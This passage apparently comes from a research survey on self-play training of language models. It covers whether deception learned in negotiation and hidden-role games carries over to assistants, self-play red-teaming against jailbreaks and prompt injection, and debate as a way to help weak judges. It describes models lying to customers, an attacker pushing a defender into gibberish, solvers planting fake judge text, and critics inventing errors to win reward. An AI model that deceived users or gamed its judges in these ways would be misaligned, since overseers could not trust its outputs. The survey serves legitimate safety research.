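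Evidence on repeated dealings comes mostly from people. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) draws on twelve games of Diplomacy in which players marked their own lies. Deceptive messages about moves made up less than 1.7% of the total. Players need their allies for many rounds, so frequent lying would hurt them, but one lie at the right moment can decide a game. A low rate of lying therefore doesn't make a player safe to trust. The bargainers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment had no memory of earlier deals, so the experiment doesn't test whether a lasting relationship would have kept them honest.

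### Does deception carry over outside the game?

The most direct measurement comes from He et al., who used the AI-LieDar test described earlier. In one of the test's 290 conversations, the assistant is selling a product with a faulty zipper. GPT-6 Luna played the human and judged the answers.

| Version of the model | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
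| After imitating winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the games clearly affected the assistant's behavior, but did not make it lie more in general. Imitation made the assistant more likely to mention the zipper. Reinforcement learning then replaced many outright falsehoods with partial lies, without significantly changing how often the assistant answered truthfully. The model's deception of other players changed in a similar way.

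The experiment provides limited evidence about self-play. The model controlled one player against a fixed opponent because the self-play version had collapsed. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on games without hidden roles, so reinforcement learning in general could have caused some of the shift towards evasive answers.

Other studies tested models in situations closer to their training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models on cheap groceries and tested them on goods in three higher price ranges, and honesty fell in all three. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one simulated task often appeared in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language frequently missed these habits, so an assistant can pass such tests and still have learned to deceive.

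In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026), models competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after seeing the results. On unfamiliar contracts, deceptive strategies worked better than honest ones. An honest bid depends on what the bidder can do, whereas a false claim of experience can be reused for any contract, especially since the client in this experiment could not check it. The models' weights never changed, so this result concerns the strategies and does not show what training does to a model.

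Training outside games gives another reason for concern. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) extends the work on emergent misalignment by fine-tuning open models on examples of bad behaviour and testing them for dishonesty. But those models imitate harmful examples, whereas a model rewarded for winning a game might learn something narrower, such as how to play a werewolf when instructed to.

The arguments that go beyond these measurements are conjecture. Sarkar and colleagues think their crewmates' habit of saying whatever convinces others could be dangerous outside the game, but they did not test the model there. *Four Bridges* speculates that models acquire deceptive dispositions in training and may show them wherever similar incentives arise. It offers some indirect support, because two methods developed to make models more honest in other situations also reduced deception in its game.

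*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes the opposite view of some game-playing programs. It considers one that manipulates opponents' beliefs in hidden-role games and another, trained by self-play, that bluffs in Liar's Poker. It argues that their methods of deception can't work in ordinary life because they depend on fixed roles or a short list of legal moves. The argument is convincing for a program that can mislead only by making a bid, but much weaker for a language model, which deceives with ordinary sentences that it can also use with a customer.

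## Attacker and defender in one model: self-play as safety training

A copy that learns to trick another copy can also help developers, because every trick that works exposes a weakness they can train away. Developers already test chat models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, requests worded to make a model give help it would normally refuse.

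Usually, people or an attacker model find attacks that work on a finished model, developers train the model to resist them, and the search begins again. The defender always lags behind because it trains on attacks from the previous round. An attacker model trained against a fixed defender can also keep succeeding with one attack instead of finding new ones. Self-play trains both at once, so an attack stops working soon after the attacker finds it.

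### Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a single set of weights for both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025. Each round starts with a harmful or harmless seed request. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to make its purpose harder to recognise, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. As the defender, it then answers the rewritten request. The model reasons before each turn, but only the final text is passed to the other role.

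WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite score. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

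| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

Two smaller rewards are separate from the zero-sum reward. Both roles gain points for following the reasoning format and lose points for breaking it, and the attacker gains points if WildGuard classifies the rewritten request the same way as the seed. The program normalises advantages separately for each role, much as SPIRAL keeps separate baselines, then updates the shared weights with both sets.

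### Refusing everything and writing nonsense

A defender that received only harmful requests could win every round by refusing. Half of the 26,000 seeds are therefore harmless, and in the table, refusing one of them scores two points less than answering it. LLM-LAT, another safety method that Liu and colleagues tested, blocked nearly all harmful requests, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered in one test from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the model answered 94.8%.

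Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that if the attacker's reward is simply the defender's reward reversed, the attacker can win easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. In the table above, a garbled reply to a harmful request would probably count as harmless but not a refusal, which would raise the attacker's score from −2 to 0. Self-RedTeam checks the class of the request, but this only partly limits the problem, because a rewritten request can lose the seed's meaning and still be classed as harmful.

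In AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, the attacker has a different goal. It wins if the defender complies when the seed is harmful or deflects the request when the seed is harmless. Gibberish produces neither result, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A judge also checks whether the new request keeps the seed's meaning, and an attack that fails this check can never win against one that passes.

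*Be Your Own Red Teamer (2026)* also has one model play both attacker and defender, but keeps their rewards opposed. An outside judge scores each reply from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance with a prohibited request. This score alone would favour refusing everything.

### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible request is safe according to the judge. Their proof uses a simplified game in which a harmful reply scores −1 and a safe one at least 0, so a defender that refuses everything never scores below 0.

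At an equilibrium, no request gets a harmful reply. If one did, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's score to −1. Since the attacker can't improve on its equilibrium strategy, the defender's average score at the equilibrium would already have to be −1. But the defender could raise that average to at least 0 by refusing every request, so this could not be an equilibrium.

The training reward fits this proof only if harm is weighted more heavily than refusal. With equal weights, a harmful answer to a request judged harmless scores 0, the same as refusing that request. If harm were worth two points and refusal one, the harmful answer would score −1 and the refusal +1, as the proof requires.

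The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will find one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker in the proof can choose any request, while the attacker in training tries only requests it is reasonably likely to write, and training stops after 200 updates. The proof also lets either side change its strategy alone, but the two roles share weights, so an update to one changes the other too.

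Tests show that the trained models are still far from the ideal. In training, the defender's share of harmless replies came close to 100% against its own attacker. But X-Teaming, an automated method that spreads an attack over several turns, still succeeded in 66% of cases against the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, down from 76% before training.

Even a true equilibrium would protect only against harm that the judge detects. If WildGuard wrongly marks safe replies on some medical topic as harmful, the attacker is rewarded for steering towards that topic and the defender learns to avoid it. If WildGuard misses some kind of dangerous advice, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so training does not discourage the defender from giving it.

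To test whether their gains depended on WildGuard, Liu and colleagues repeated the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with another classifier, Qwen3Guard. The resulting model did better on 8 of 11 measures than the one trained with WildGuard, though it answered slightly fewer harmless requests. Training also still improved results on the automated attacks when different judges scored them. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one classifier, though the classifiers may make some of the same mistakes.

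### Results against fixed training data

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a model only as a defender, on a fixed set of requests. They also repeated both kinds of training with 30,000 ordinary examples mixed in, whose replies the original model had written. The first four rows below give the share of disguised harmful requests to which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave a harmful answer, so lower is better. In the last two rows, higher is better.

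| Test | Before | Defender only | Self-play | Defender only, with examples | Self-play, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious requests answered | 99.2% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
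| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 36.9% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced a safer model than defender-only training on most of these tests, but its lead was smaller on other models. With the ordinary examples, the attack success rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on WildJailbreak was 48.9% after self-play and 56.6% after defender-only training. On HarmBench the rates were nearly equal, at 16.1% and 15.9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The advantage was therefore clearest on material close to the training data, since the seed requests also came from WildJailbreak. The abstract's improvement of "up to 95%" matches Llama's fall from 6.3% to 0.3% on plain harmful requests, few of which had worked before.

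The comparison also can't show how much an adapting attacker contributes. The defender-only model seems to have trained on plain seed requests, whereas self-play rewrote half the seeds and produced 50% more training samples. Some of the gain may come from training on disguised requests, which a fixed attacker could also supply.

#### Variety of attacks

The effect on the attacker is easier to see. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks came to use the same tactic, according to GPT-4o's sorting of them into 35 types. The attacker turned seeds on unrelated subjects into requests about disinformation campaigns. It also preserved the seed's class less often as training went on, and only about 60% of the time by the end.

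With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, which reflects how evenly the attacker used them, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed opponent. A measure of the attacks' variety in meaning was also 17.8% higher. But with an effective number of only 4.6 out of 35, the defender still rarely met many of the tactics.

#### Helpfulness

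Without the ordinary examples, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, and adding them restored it. They helped less on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as length limits. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 80.4% to 69.1% after self-play and recovered only to 74.3% with the examples. Llama's fell from 77.3% to 54.7% and recovered to 69.3%. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, hardly changed.

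The contest between attacker and defender probably wasn't the main cause. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and used no ordinary examples, the larger Qwen scored 79.9% on IFEval and 37.7% on AlpacaEval 2 after self-play. This version was slightly safer on WildJailbreak than the recommended method. On Llama, however, removing the reasoning made the model too cautious, and it answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

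### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between the two roles. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. Sharing can also weaken the attacker, because a safety-trained model may refuse to write attacks, as their Llama model did. AdvGame therefore trains two models. It also has the judge choose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one.

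They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using their own tests and an earlier version of Self-RedTeam. The figures are again the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

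The fourth row tests the effect of the attacker's adaptation, which the Self-RedTeam comparison did not. An attacker that learned only the output format produced most of the improvement, and letting it learn to attack roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak. How the judge compared replies mattered more than whether the attacker learned to attack. AdvGame's lead is thus weak evidence against shared weights, since the two methods also differ in their judges, rewards and learning algorithms. AdvGame also made Llama overcautious, reducing the share of harmless but suspicious requests it answered from 98.8% to 69.9%.

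*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacker-defender training at OpenAI that used about as much compute as the company uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or file that an assistant reads during a task. The attacker may change only certain material and gets a reward of 0 if it changes anything else. The defender must resist the attack and finish the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to work.

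In early runs with one defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks, even though both sides were learning. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. In smaller controlled experiments, defenders also became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker learned too.

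OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In a simulated exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. In a more independent test, the model resisted every attack in a set that human red-teamers had written for a 2025 competition. On the hardest attacks and on kinds of task kept out of training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of attempts.

### Debate before a judge

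Self-RedTeam needs a judge that can recognise a harmful answer. For a long proof or an unfamiliar scientific claim, the judge may not know which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using self-play to help the judge. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

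The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining it. Suppose one debater says that a 200-step calculation gives 40, and the other says it gives 42. The dishonest debater has to defend every step, while the honest one can point to the step where the other went wrong. The judge then checks only that step instead of repeating the whole calculation.

Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads one argument can settle questions in the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect play on both sides, debate extends this to PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger. In a first experiment, the debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

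*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate (2023)* connects debate to self-play. If a debate procedure works for a type of question, the debater with the correct answer can earn a higher expected reward than its opponent, whatever the opponent does, even with limited computing time. Self-play that reached an equilibrium would then favour the truth. As with Self-RedTeam, the result depends on reaching that equilibrium and on a judge that applies the procedure correctly.

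The main objection is that the reward goes to whichever side convinces the judge. If an invented flaw is as convincing as a real one, training reinforces both, and the invented flaw is usually easier to produce.

#### Debating a hidden story

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about a short story, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

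The debaters first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4. In self-play, the program sampled two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. Training then favoured the speech that led to greater confidence, whether or not the answer was right.

The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the model that had only imitated debates. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup they call consultancy. That model became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the consultancy model quoted less and repeated itself more.

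These results support debate, but not the idea that refutation makes it work. The researchers compared several ways of presenting the arguments, averaged over different stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side only | 68% |
| Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both sides together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

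Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. Judges were as accurate after one round, which left no chance to reply, as after two. The experiment gave the debaters an advantage by hiding the story from the judge, so it is weaker evidence about questions where the judge has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

#### Solver and critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed this advantage by using mathematics problems. One Gemini model learned both to solve problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker, frozen Gemini model voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

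Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look like it came from the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this didn't happen, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. A frozen critic didn't help, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the solver.

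The same study provides some of the best evidence for the objection. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with a limit of up to 150 words, and they think that without such restrictions the critic will manipulate the judge by default. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but training for reward made it quibble with them anyway. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, though the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

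Another test shows that arguing for the truth can be hard. The researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly, although a separate experiment showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues also describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with false objections. That model could already solve most of the problems before training, which may have left the critic fewer real errors to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* does not train the debaters, but it reports a compatible finding that debate helps a weak judge only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

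#### People as judges

The original proposal had a person as the judge, while the training experiments used models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, without any debate training, argued about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. In the main experiment, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single persuader did not raise it.

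57.6% is not far above chance when there are two answers to choose from, but many participants had started with a false belief about the subject. Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar models discuss a debate, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected themselves. In more varied panels, minorities with the wrong answer changed their minds more often than those with the right one.
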